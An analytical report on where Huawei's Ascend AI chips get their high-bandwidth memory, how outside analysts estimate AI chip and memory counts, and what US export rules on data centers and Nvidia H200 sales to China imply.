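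If a data center starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold after it receives the chips, its owner or operator needs a license for the change. Data centers already doing so before the rule came out have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to get one. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that picks products for online shoppers, so the operator may also need to know what its customers are computing.

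Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier data center arrangements are open to challenge. Past rentals to Chinese companies, even if proven, are therefore not clear evidence of a violation. For new sales, a chip company will have to ask who owns the data center and who its customers are. Those customers can change long after the chips arrive, and usually only the data center's operator knows when they do.

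## Where does Huawei get its memory?

Huawei publishes how much memory its AI chips have and how fast it is, but not who makes it. In September 2025, Huawei announced that its next generation of AI chips, the Ascend 950, would use two "proprietary HBMs" called HiBL 1.0 and HiZQ 2.0.

Huawei could be using foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before the US controls of December 2024, or buying foreign memory that has reached China since then. It could also be buying from CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, or from factories that it allegedly controls. Huawei may be using more than one of these sources, and the evidence points to different ones for different chips.

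### What Huawei has announced

The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same logic dies but different memory. Huawei designed the 950PR, which uses the cheaper HiBL 1.0, for recommendation software and for "prefill", the step in which a language model takes in the whole prompt at once. It designed the 950DT, which uses HiZQ 2.0, for training models and for "decode", the step in which a model writes its answer piece by piece. Decode needs faster memory because the chip must reread the model's parameters for each piece.

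Tom's Hardware listed the memory of each chip on Huawei's 2025 roadmap, which scheduled the Ascend 960 for the end of 2027. Huawei now plans to release a version called the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026).

| AI chip | Release | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | Early 2025 | 128 gigabytes | 3.2 terabytes a second |
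| Ascend 950PR (HiBL 1.0) | Early 2026 | 128 gigabytes | 1.6 terabytes a second |
| Ascend 950DT (HiZQ 2.0) | Planned for late 2026 | 144 gigabytes | 4.0 terabytes a second |
| Ascend 960DT | Planned for early 2027 | 288 gigabytes | 9.6 terabytes a second |
| Ascend 970 | Planned for late 2028 | 288 gigabytes | 14.4 terabytes a second |

Huawei's brand on the memory is little evidence that Huawei makes it. Huawei also puts its Ascend name on the logic dies in its AI chips, but TSMC and the Chinese foundry SMIC made them. Huawei may have designed the memory and hired a manufacturer, or it may have put its name on a supplier's product.

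It is also unclear whether the memory follows the industry standard for HBM. Tom's Hardware calls it "HBM-like". This matters because an ordinary stack from Samsung or SK Hynix would work only in a chip with a standard interface.

### Clues in the published figures

Each of the 910C's eight memory stacks holds 16 gigabytes and transfers about 400 gigabytes a second. That fits HBM2E, the generation before HBM3.

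The 950DT needs much better memory stacks than the 910C. In a 2026 report on Huawei's chips, Epoch AI assumes that the 950DT has room for four stacks. Each would then have to transfer about 1,000 gigabytes a second, more than twice as much as a stack in the 910C. Huawei also lists a version with the same bandwidth but only 96 gigabytes of memory, and Epoch AI expects the chips made in 2026 to be this version. Even these would need 24 gigabytes per stack.

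If the 960DT has eight stacks, each must hold 36 gigabytes and transfer 1,200 gigabytes a second. Those are typical figures for HBM3E from the South Korean makers.

The 950PR has the same memory capacity as the older 910C but only half the bandwidth. Epoch AI concludes that it probably doesn't use HBM, but something closer to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM found in phones. A purported picture of the chip supports this, because the parts that look like memory are too far from the logic dies for HBM. The picture may not be genuine, but the low bandwidth comes from Huawei's own figures. Epoch AI also considers it possible that CXMT designed a special type of DRAM for Huawei.

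If Epoch AI is right that the 950PR uses LPDDR, it is the new chip whose memory supply is easiest to explain. Several companies, including CXMT, make LPDDR in large quantities, and the US control on HBM doesn't cover it. Epoch AI estimates that the 950PR will make up half of the AI chips Huawei produces in 2026, so a large part of Huawei's output may not depend on HBM.

### Old foreign stock

The evidence for old foreign memory is strongest for the 910C, because a laboratory has examined the chip. TechInsights (2025) announced in August that it had received a 910C and completed its first analyses, but it released the results only to some subscribers. Its finding of Samsung and SK Hynix memory became public in October. Bloomberg Law described the HBM as an older generation, which agrees with the calculation above.

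In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), Patel, Kourabi and colleagues at the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis explain how Huawei could have obtained so much high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They write that Samsung had failed to get its HBM into Western AI chips and sold it to Chinese customers, who passed it on to Huawei. They estimate that China acquired 13 million stacks from all foreign sources, most of them shortly before the export controls took effect.

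The memory may have reached Huawei illegally even if it entered China before the HBM controls, because the 2020 restrictions on supplying Huawei already applied. It could have been sold legally to another Chinese company and then transferred illegally to Huawei.

The teardown is strong evidence of who made the memory, but the account of how it reached Huawei depends on SemiAnalysis's data and sources. Epoch AI's report starts from SemiAnalysis's figure for the size of the stockpile, so it doesn't independently confirm it.

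Old stock is a much weaker explanation for the memory in Huawei's newer chips. According to Epoch AI, the stockpile consisted largely of 16-gigabyte HBM2E stacks, which are too small and too slow for the 950DT. Epoch AI therefore expects Huawei to use what remains in more 910Cs. The stockpile could also have included some faster memory, but there is no public evidence that Huawei had enough for a whole product line.

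The stockpile should also be nearly gone. Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, while in Epoch AI's model, Huawei uses up its share in 2026. Memory that arrived after the ban may explain part of the difference, since it would have made the old stock last longer.

### Foreign memory that arrived after the ban

In early November 2026, The Information reported that Huawei had told some customers that the 960DT would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory. Huawei had also reportedly asked some customers to find the memory themselves, because Chinese companies couldn't make enough. The report drew on interviews with smugglers, Huawei customers and others familiar with the company's supply chain, according to *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026).

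It would be unusual for customers to supply the memory for the AI chips they buy. Memory stacks go into the package before the chip is finished, so customers would presumably have to deliver them to Huawei or its packaging firm. The customer would know which dealer sold it the memory, but Huawei might not, and Samsung or SK Hynix might know only the first buyer.

The arrangement would also require the 960DT to accept standard HBM. If the report is accurate, either Huawei's "proprietary" memory is compatible with Samsung's and SK Hynix's, or the 960DT uses a different kind of memory from the 950DT.

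Other reporting supports the general claim that foreign HBM still reaches China. A week earlier, according to Popa, Reuters' sources said that Chinese companies were getting it through unofficial channels, sometimes at several times the normal price. In 2025, Patel and colleagues believed that two companies had stopped moving Samsung memory into China, but they didn't rule out other sources. The Information described one route that relies on the legal gap for memory inside a processor package and reported that many stacks crack or warp on the way.

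Stan quotes the technology site TechRadar, which objected that The Information relied heavily on anonymous dealers and reported no shipment volumes, seizures, company names or failure rates. Dealers may also exaggerate the demand for what they sell. But the claim about the 960DT concerns what Huawei told its customers, and the people interviewed included some customers. That makes it more credible than a dealer's guess about where the memory ends up. The claim describes a plan, however, and Huawei could change suppliers before the chip comes out.

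Samsung and SK Hynix both told The Information that they comply with export rules. As Stan reports it, Samsung gave only this general assurance, while SK Hynix added that it hasn't supplied Huawei since 2020. These statements can be true even if the report is accurate, because a memory stack can change hands several times after the maker sells it. The 910C is a precedent, since it contained SK Hynix memory that must have reached Huawei without a direct sale if SK Hynix's statement is correct.

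The price is a better reason to doubt that Huawei can build many chips this way. A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that an HBM3E stack cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Eight stacks would cost about $32,000, not counting any that broke. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for an entire 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's much more powerful B300. Chinese customers who can't get Nvidia chips might still pay, and the cost may be one reason Huawei would rather have them buy the memory. But a large order would probably push the price higher.

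The 950DT could also contain smuggled memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make about 80,000 of these chips in 2026 with smuggled HBM. It bases the estimate on unexplained revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, and warns that the figure is highly speculative and should be treated as a scenario.

### CXMT

CXMT would be the simplest answer if it could make enough HBM, since Huawei would be an obvious customer. CXMT may well have made the memory in Huawei's 950PR. Epoch AI judges that by early 2026 CXMT was making enough LPDDR for hundreds of thousands of those chips, though this doesn't show that it supplied Huawei.

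More direct evidence suggests that the two companies have worked together on HBM. Han and Li report in *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* that CXMT delivered HBM3 samples to Huawei and its partners in 2025. Tom's Hardware found the news surprising because Huawei had said that the Ascend 950 would use its own types of memory rather than HBM3. HiZQ 2.0 may be CXMT memory under a Huawei brand, which would explain the samples. Huawei might also have been testing a backup, or memory for a later chip, since customers test many samples that they never buy in volume.

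CXMT intended to mass-produce HBM3 in 2026 but pushed the project back to the second half of the year because of technical problems, according to Mujtaba in *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*.

The most detailed figures come from Reuters' two unnamed sources in late October. They put the yield at 20 to 30 percent and described two versions of CXMT's newer HBM3E, a standard design and an update meant to improve the yield. Popa writes that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese designers of AI chips. One source said the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E and would probably cost more than comparable foreign products.

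That performance may be enough for the 950DT but probably not for the 960DT. A standard HBM3 stack transfers about 820 gigabytes a second, so eight would give the 960DT only 6.6 terabytes a second, instead of the 9.6 Huawei has announced. CXMT's product may be somewhat faster than standard HBM3, and Huawei could lower the chip's specifications. Still, the shortfall fits The Information's claim that the 960DT will mostly use foreign memory.

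The timing casts doubt on CXMT as the supplier for either chip. Huawei planned to release the 950DT in the last quarter of 2026, just as CXMT was preparing for limited production of HBM3E. Huawei's packaging firm would also need time to build the finished memory stacks into chips. CXMT could have supplied HBM3 made earlier in the year, but Downing found in late November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume.

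Epoch AI is more optimistic, estimating that CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese memory maker, could together supply enough HBM for about 240,000 950DTs in 2026, three times as many as smuggled memory would allow. This would take nearly a million working stacks. The estimate relies on forecasts of how many wafers CXMT would devote to HBM rather than on observed deliveries. The reports from October and November suggest that the true number is lower.

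A stack that contains CXMT's DRAM may not come entirely from CXMT. Patel and colleagues note that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron stack their own dies, whereas Chinese packaging firms such as JCET and Tongfu are building the capacity to stack CXMT's. Huawei could also design the base die at the bottom of the stack, which would give it some reason to call the memory its own even if CXMT had made most of the silicon.

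### Factories linked to Huawei

Analysts have claimed for several years that Huawei secretly controls a network of chip factories. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) named the Shenzhen memory company SwaySure as a Huawei affiliate. It described a state-backed group of companies that makes equipment, materials, logic dies and memory, and argued that companies in the group that weren't on the US Entity List could import tools that Huawei can't buy. It cited earlier reports on the network by Nikkei Asia and Bloomberg, and a letter from a US House committee.

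The claims about memory became more specific in July 2026. *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* (Li, 2026) reported that Huawei was working with SwaySure and the Chinese government on a DRAM factory in Shenzhen. The next week, *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (Amir, 2026) described an alleged joint venture between Huawei and SwaySure that was building and operating DRAM factories. The venture was supposedly part of a network of at least 11 factories that Huawei ran through state-owned companies. Huawei denies that the network exists.

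The denial is weak evidence, because admitting to such factories could lead the United States to cut off their supply of equipment. The number of articles making the allegation isn't strong evidence either, because much of the coverage may go back to the same few sources. Amir, for example, relies on the news site Blocks & Files, which had collected media reports and posts by analysts. Ownership records, or testimony from people who had worked at the factories, would be more convincing.

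Even if Huawei controls SwaySure, SwaySure may not make the memory in Huawei's AI chips. The July reports are about DRAM factories, not HBM, and a new factory takes years to build and bring to full production. According to Epoch AI, the 950PR was already in mass production in the first quarter of 2026, months before those reports. Epoch AI expects SwaySure to have meaningful HBM capacity by 2030, but its model of Huawei's production through 2028 includes only CXMT and XMC as Chinese sources.

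The allegation is therefore more relevant to Huawei's future memory supply than to its present one. If Huawei does get its own memory factories, outsiders will have even less information about its supply. An outside supplier's customers, investors or rivals might reveal something about its sales, whereas a factory that Huawei secretly controlled could deliver memory without an ordinary sale.

### Huawei's design for a custom stack

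Huawei is also researching HBM. In February 2027, it will present the paper *A 64-Channel 4096-DQ Custom HBM* at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference in San Francisco, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* (2026). A "DQ" is a data connection, so the stack can send or receive 4,096 bits at once. HBM4, the newest standard type, has 2,048 connections, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins*. HBM3E has 1,024.

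The number of connections matters because of how it affects bandwidth:

bandwidth (gigabytes per second) = number of data connections × speed of each connection (gigabits per second) ÷ 8

A stack with 1,024 connections has to run each of them at about 9.4 gigabits a second to deliver 1,200 gigabytes a second. With 4,096 connections, about 2.3 gigabits a second is enough. A very wide stack could therefore match the bandwidth of HBM3E with much slower DRAM, which would suit Huawei, whose manufacturer is behind the South Korean memory makers. At the same conference, Samsung will present an HBM4E stack that runs at 17 gigabits a second per connection. If that stack also has 2,048 connections, Huawei's would have to run at 8.5 gigabits a second to match it.

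The full title mentions two other unusual features. The stack contains its own memory controllers, the circuits that schedule reads and writes. These normally sit on the processor's logic die. The stack also has five layers joined by "wafer-on-wafer hybrid bonding", in which the manufacturer joins whole wafers, copper to copper, and then cuts them into stacks. The copper joints can be much smaller than solder joints, which leaves room for more connections.

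The drawback is that the manufacturer, unlike SK Hynix, can't throw out faulty dies before stacking them. If 80 percent of the dies on each wafer work and the faults are randomly distributed, only about a third of the five-layer stacks would have no faulty die (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Spare circuits could make some of the others usable, but the process may still be too wasteful for a product, even if it is good enough for a prototype.

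The paper is good evidence that Huawei has engineers who can design HBM, but it doesn't show who can manufacture it. Nvidia, for example, designs some of the world's most advanced logic dies but owns no factory that could make them. A research paper needs only a few working samples, which could come from a pilot line that processes a handful of wafers, while producing AI chips in volume takes millions of stacks at a tolerable yield and cost. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) notes that the news report about the paper didn't establish how close the technology was to commercial production.

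Several Chinese companies have some of the necessary skills. CXMT will present its own research on bonding wafers with copper at the conference, according to Yicai Global, and Epoch AI notes that YMTC, another Chinese company, already uses hybrid bonding to make flash memory. Neither fact shows that either company works with Huawei on this design. The paper itself may offer better clues, since its author list could include people from a manufacturer, and a photograph of the die would let analysts compare the layout with known products.

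The design probably has nothing to do with the 910C or the Ascend 950, since new types of memory usually take years to get from a research paper to mass production. If Huawei uses it in a later chip, that chip will be much harder to build with smuggled memory, because an ordinary Samsung or SK Hynix stack wouldn't fit.

### The likeliest source for each chip

The table gives a rough probability that each source provides the largest share of a chip's memory. The numbers are judgments based on the evidence above, not the output of a model. "CXMT" includes the smaller supplier XMC.

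| AI chip | Old foreign stock | New foreign memory | CXMT | Factories linked to Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 90% | 9% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Ascend 950PR | 5% | 10% | 80% | 5% |
| Ascend 950DT | 10% | 45% | 40% | 5% |
| Ascend 960DT, first year | 5% | 65% | 25% | 5% |

Only the 910C's memory source has been confirmed by physical evidence. The main doubt is how much of that memory arrived after the ban, which a teardown can't easily show. CXMT is the most likely supplier for the 950PR because it makes suitable memory in volume and Huawei can't openly buy from Samsung or SK Hynix. Huawei could still be getting ordinary foreign memory through intermediaries, which would attract much less attention than getting HBM that way.

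The 950DT is about equally likely to use Chinese or foreign memory. Epoch AI's model puts the odds at three to one for Chinese memory, but later reports about CXMT's yields and schedule make foreign memory more likely. If Huawei sold large numbers of these chips before the end of 2026, that would be evidence that the memory was foreign, because CXMT could hardly have made enough stacks in time. For the 960DT, The Information's report and the required bandwidth suggest foreign memory. The probability would be higher if the report were not anonymously sourced and CXMT did not have most of 2027 to improve.

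A teardown of the 950DT would be the most useful observation. If the DRAM dies matched CXMT's known products, CXMT would be the supplier for that sample, though another company might have stacked the dies. A layout that matched no known memory would make a secret factory much more likely. If the dies were South Korean, investigators could then check the date of manufacture, which standard HBM stores in its identification register. A stack made in 2025 or later can't have come from the old stockpile. An earlier date would be less conclusive, because a dealer could have kept the stack outside China and brought it in after the ban.

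The same test would work on the 960DT. But if customers are supplying their own memory, two chips of the same model could contain stacks from different makers, so a laboratory would need to test samples from several customers.

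## How well can AI chips and memory be counted from outside?

Outsiders can count the AI chips of the large US designers fairly well, because those companies publish their revenue. Counts of Huawei's chips are much less certain. One estimate of its 2026 output is about 300,000 chips and another is 1.5 million. Nearly all of the difference comes from assumptions about memory.

### From revenue to memory stacks

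Nvidia doesn't publish how many memory stacks it uses. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group estimates the parts that go into Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips. The model behind its AI Chip Components explorer estimates the number of chips from financial figures, then uses that number to estimate the parts.

The model divides each designer's revenue among its products, then uses estimated prices to convert that revenue into a number of chips. Companies report revenue for whole divisions, so the group has to estimate the mix of products. This is hardest in quarters when a designer sells two generations of chips at once.

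Revenue also leaves out chips that a company has made but not sold. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, and Epoch AI converts the AI-chip portion into units. Companies record inventory at what it cost to make, so the conversion has to divide by production cost, not selling price. Epoch AI estimates that an H200 costs $3,480 to produce. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the reported price for Chinese buyers at about $27,000. Dividing the inventory by that price would miss about seven out of eight chips.

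The model then moves the chips back in time, because a chip sold in April may contain memory that went into its package in February. It assumes a gap of about eight weeks and assigns two-thirds of each quarter's memory use to the quarter before. The last step turns chips into parts:

packages started = working chips ÷ packaging yield

HBM spending = packages started × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte

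Packaging yield is the share of packages that work. When a package fails, its memory is lost too. Epoch AI expresses HBM in dollars because its figures for the whole market are in dollars, but the same method gives a number of stacks. Suppose Nvidia needs 100,000 working B200s, each with eight stacks, and 95 percent of the packages work. Nvidia must start about 105,000 packages, which takes about 842,000 stacks, and about 42,000 of those stacks end up in failed packages.

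To find each designer's share, Epoch AI also needs the size of the whole HBM market. Micron has estimated it at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. For single quarters, Epoch AI divides one memory maker's HBM revenue by its estimated market share. For example, if a company earned $5 billion from HBM and had half the market, the total would be $10 billion. But if its true share was 55 percent, the total would be $9.1 billion, and every designer's share would be about a tenth higher.

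Nvidia's write-off of H20 chips provided a test of the method. In April 2025, new US restrictions stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20 chips it had made for that market, and it wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Dividing this by the estimated production cost per chip gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matches separate reports of how many were left unsold.

### Nvidia's share of the world's memory

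The main result is that Nvidia went from using less than half of the world's HBM to using more than two-thirds within a year.

| Component | Nvidia, 2024 | Nvidia, 2025 | All four designers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM, by value | 45.6% | 69.3% | About 90% |
| Advanced packaging | 53.4% | 58.5% | About 87% |
| Leading-edge logic wafers | 5.4% | 7.4% | About 10% |

Nvidia's HBM use nearly tripled, from $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion, while the market only doubled. Epoch AI attributes this to newer chips, which carry far more memory, and to US export controls, which freed up memory that Chinese companies would otherwise have bought. By the last quarter of 2025, the four designers were using an estimated 97 percent of the world's supply.

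To measure the uncertainty, Epoch AI runs its model 10,000 times, varying prices, yields and other inputs, and reports the range of the middle 90 percent of results. This range can be wide for a single company and quarter. For Google's chips in the first quarter of 2026, the central estimate is 441,000, with a range of 261,000 to 628,000. Epoch AI has more confidence in its annual totals, because a mistake about timing often only moves chips from one quarter to the next. Even for the whole of 2025, though, about 5 percent of the runs show the four designers using more HBM than the world produced.

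Comparison with other analysts' estimates suggests that Epoch AI's figures are good for Nvidia and rougher for smaller buyers. TrendForce put Nvidia's share of HBM in 2025 at 68 percent, almost the same as Epoch AI's 69. But it put AMD's share at 10 percent and Amazon's at 8, compared with Epoch AI's 7 and 6. Epoch AI's own figures also differ a little between publications. In a separate analysis, it put the four designers' share of packaging in 2025 at over 90 percent and their share of logic at about 12 percent.

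Analysts can't simply repeat any of this for Huawei, which doesn't publish its revenue from AI chips or the price it pays for memory. They have to start instead from the parts they think Huawei has.

### The bottleneck formula

An AI chip needs both logic dies and memory, so whichever runs out first limits production:

finished chips = y × min(D ÷ d, M ÷ k)

Here D is the number of working logic dies and d is the number of dies per chip. M is the number of memory stacks and k is the number of stacks per chip. y is the packaging yield, and "min" means the smaller of the two values.

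Suppose a company has 2 million logic dies and 7 million memory stacks, and each chip takes two dies and eight stacks, as Huawei's Ascend 910C does. The dies are enough for 1 million chips, but the memory is enough for only 875,000. If the company also has 2 million stacks that outsiders don't know about, it has enough memory for 1,125,000 chips, and the logic dies become the limit. The stock figures are illustrative, not estimates of what Huawei holds.

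| Memory stacks | Limit from logic dies | Limit from memory | Finished chips at 75% yield | Finished chips at 90% yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 1,000,000 | 875,000 | 656,000 | 788,000 |
| 9 million | 1,000,000 | 1,125,000 | 750,000 | 900,000 |

The two million hidden memory stacks increase the company's memory by 29 percent but its chip output by only 14 percent, because half of them can't be used until the company gets more logic dies. Miscounting memory therefore greatly distorts an estimate of chip output, but only when memory is scarce.

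The ranges in the table also overlap. If the company finished 760,000 chips, it could have used 7 million stacks at a yield of 87 percent, or had 9 million and a yield of 76 percent. An outsider who doesn't know the yield can't rule out the hidden memory even with a perfect count of finished chips.

The formula assumes that the company makes one type of chip and uses up whichever part is scarcer. But the company might save memory for a later model, or make some chips that need fewer stacks. Huawei's older 910B, for example, uses one logic die and four stacks, so the same memory is enough for twice as many chips.

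### Seven million stacks in one month

The most important input for Huawei is the stock of foreign memory that China built up before the US controls. A widely repeated figure is that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in December 2024, between the announcement of the controls and the compliance deadline.

The figure comes from SemiAnalysis, whose *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* gave a total of 13 million stacks from all sources in April 2025. That September, Patel and colleagues at the firm wrote that Samsung had supplied 11.4 million of these directly, including 7 million in the one-month gap, and that the rest came from other suppliers or by other routes.

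Later accounts add no independent evidence for these numbers, so a reader who finds them in several places could mistake one group's count of the stacks for several. The Korea Times' *US regulations on China-bound chips to weigh on Samsung Electronics* (2025) credits SemiAnalysis for the 13 million, and The Decoder's *Huawei’s AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* relies on the same firm. AI Frontiers says only that Chinese companies "reportedly" stockpiled 7 million Samsung chips. Epoch AI's announcement of its explorer called the 7 million an estimate without naming the source, but its methodology names SemiAnalysis.

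It is also unclear how much of the total went to Huawei. In April 2025, The Korea Times cited SemiAnalysis as saying that Huawei had stockpiled all 13 million stacks, but in September Patel and colleagues wrote that China had acquired them. Epoch AI's report on Huawei attributes the whole stock to the company in one footnote but assumes in the next that the company received 80 percent. The other 20 percent would be 2.6 million stacks, enough for 325,000 Ascend 910Cs before packaging losses.

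Independent evidence also points to stockpiling by Chinese companies. The Manila Times' *Chinese firms stockpile Samsung HBM chips* (2024) reported in August, citing three sources, that Huawei, Baidu and others had been buying more Samsung HBM since early that year because they expected US restrictions. One source said China accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024. The article supports the general account but does not cover December.

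Epoch AI's market figures offer a partial check. In the last quarter of 2024, about $2.65 billion of HBM, or 36 percent of the world's supply, didn't go to the four US designers. Epoch values 7 million older 16-gigabyte stacks at $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, so they would fit within that amount, but at those prices any number up to at least 11 million would fit too. The share going elsewhere was between 32 and 36 percent in every quarter of 2024, so the last quarter doesn't stand out much. Its dollar value grew by roughly $1 billion from the third quarter, a little less than the value of 7 million stacks, although Samsung would have been selling some memory to China in the third quarter too.

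The speed of the shipments is another reason for caution. The whole HBM market was worth about $7.5 billion that quarter, or $2.5 billion a month, so Samsung's sales to China would have equaled more than half of a normal month's sales worldwide. Samsung could hardly have made that many stacks in a month, but it could plausibly have sold them from inventory, since, according to Patel and colleagues, it had failed to get its HBM into Western AI chips. Samsung told the technology news site Wccftech in April 2025 that it strictly complies with US export rules, but this doesn't settle the matter, because most sales to China before the deadline would have complied.

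China very likely bought millions of stacks in late 2024, but the figure of 7 million could easily be off by a few million. Estimates of how many stacks are left are even less certain, because they subtract one large, uncertain number from another. Epoch AI starts with 13 million stacks and assigns 80 percent of them to Huawei, which gives 166 million gigabytes. It then subtracts 122 million gigabytes for chips Huawei had already made, including those that failed in packaging. The remaining 45 million gigabytes are enough for about 280,000 Ascend 910Cs at a packaging yield of 80 percent. If China had bought 10 million stacks instead of 13 million, the same calculation would leave enough for only 40,000.

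### How many chips does Huawei make?

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differed by a factor of four. That June, Commerce Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascend chips, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Patel and colleagues estimated 805,000 and called 200,000 far too low. Bloomberg reported, according to the engineers' association IEEE ComSoc, that Huawei planned to make 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, about twice as many as in 2025. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, uses a median scenario and a deliberately high one.

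| Source | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 | No figure |
| Bloomberg, September 2025 (910C only) | About 300,000 | 600,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | About 300,000 |
| McGuire, December 2025, median scenario | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, December 2025, high scenario | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

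The table covers only Huawei, so China's total output is larger. Other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, also make AI chips.

McGuire describes the high scenario for 2025 as double the highest public estimate, but SemiAnalysis had published almost exactly the scenario's number three months earlier. He says SemiAnalysis forecast that memory would limit production to 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. That resembles the firm's forecast for 2026, so he may have mixed up the years or used a different publication.

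It is hard to say how much of the spread in the 2025 estimates comes from memory. In the SemiAnalysis model, the HBM shortage reduced Huawei's output by 370,000 chips, from a possible 1,175,000. But the model also includes many logic dies that TSMC made for Huawei. Kessler may have counted only chips with dies made in China, which would explain much of the gap without any disagreement about memory.

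Estimates of how many dies TSMC made for Huawei have also changed a lot. In October 2024, Patel and colleagues thought TSMC had made few of Huawei's dies compared with SMIC. By September 2025, their firm put TSMC's total at more than 2.9 million and wrote that Huawei's production would have been much lower without those dies.

For 2026, memory explains nearly the whole difference between SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI. Patel and colleagues expected the foreign stock to run out and assumed no smuggling. That left about 2 million stacks from CXMT, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. They calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million if memory were not a limit. Epoch AI also expects Chinese HBM to support about 240,000 chips, but it adds three other groups:

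- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which probably use a slower memory instead of HBM
- 430,000 Ascend 910Cs, which use what is left of the foreign stock, including memory saved because Huawei used smuggled HBM in 2025
- 80,000 Ascend 950DTs with HBM smuggled in 2026

Together, these account for 1.26 million of the 1.5 million chips. The two groups agree on the number of chips with Chinese HBM partly by coincidence, because Epoch AI assumes about half as many usable stacks as the other group but also assumes that each chip needs four stacks rather than eight.

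Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is probably closer to the truth, mainly because it is newer. SemiAnalysis published its forecast ten days before Huawei announced the Ascend 950, so it couldn't have known that Huawei would build a chip around more easily available memory. However, the 750,000 figure comes from a reported production target, not from observed deliveries. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reported the target and that Huawei expected full-scale shipments only in the second half of the year. Epoch AI notes that its total matches Huawei's expectations as reported by the Wall Street Journal, but this is weak confirmation because half of the total is a Huawei target.

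An even higher estimate may have influenced US policy. The House Select Committee on China (2025) cites a Bloomberg report that when the White House decided to allow H200 sales, it considered estimates that Huawei's capacity to make the 910C would rise to "a few million" in 2026. The committee's chair doubted that China could make the chip at scale without foreign parts.

The bottleneck formula supports his doubts. Even if no package failed, two million 910Cs would need 16 million memory stacks, more than China's entire estimated stock of foreign-made stacks before Huawei used any. CXMT's expected output would add only about 2 million stacks. The White House figure makes more sense as an estimate of how many logic dies SMIC could produce, because SemiAnalysis also gets a figure in the millions when it ignores memory. If officials treated the figure as a forecast of finished chips, they overestimated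 Huawei's output several times over.

All the published estimates still put Huawei far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips from 2026 to have less than 4 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's, with an upper error bound of 6 percent. Even McGuire's high scenario gives about 4 percent. These counts are good enough to show that Huawei can't replace Nvidia as a supplier in 2026, but not whether it can meet a particular Chinese company's needs.

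### What does an exported H200 cost?

Similar counts underlie an argument about US exports. In January 2026, BIS made it easier to get a license to sell Nvidia's H200 to China. Under the rule (Federal Register, 2026), the exporter must certify that the sale won't delay any orders from US customers or take foundry capacity from similar or better chips for them. Shipments to China also can't exceed half the number of the same chips shipped to US customers. The rule doesn't explain how to check whether a sale takes capacity away.

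IFP proposes a method based on shared parts. The H200 and the newer B200 use the same kind of HBM3E stack, with six in an H200 and eight in a B200. If memory makers can't produce more of these stacks, making 100,000 H200s for China would use up the memory for 75,000 B200s (100,000 × 6 ÷ 8). A B200 has about 2.27 times the processing performance of an H200, so the United States would lose about 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained (0.75 × 2.27).

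This result depends on memory being the bottleneck. A B200 also has two large logic dies, whereas an H200 has one. If logic dies were the limit, 100,000 H200s would displace only about 50,000 B200s, and the loss would be about 1.1 times China's gain. If every part were plentiful, nothing would be lost. There is good evidence that memory was scarce. All three HBM makers told investors they had sold out their 2026 production, and according to Epoch AI's figures, the four US designers were using almost all of the supply by late 2025.

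The argument also applies only to newly made chips. IFP estimates that Nvidia had about 950,000 H200s in stock in March 2026, including 250,000 made that year for China. It also estimates that the new rule would allow exports of 787,000 to 1 million. Nvidia could therefore have filled most or all of the permitted orders from stock, without using any more memory. Exporting the older chips would reduce US supply only if a US customer would have bought them at the price offered to China, and IFP found only weak public evidence that one would. The argument is stronger for the 250,000 newer chips, which took the place of about 190,000 B200s at IFP's ratio.

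In *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to a Senate committee, Feith (2026) said that China had not received any H200s by April 2026. He thought this might reflect resistance from the Chinese government as much as US restrictions. By then, Nvidia had already used scarce memory on the new chips, though it could still sell them elsewhere.

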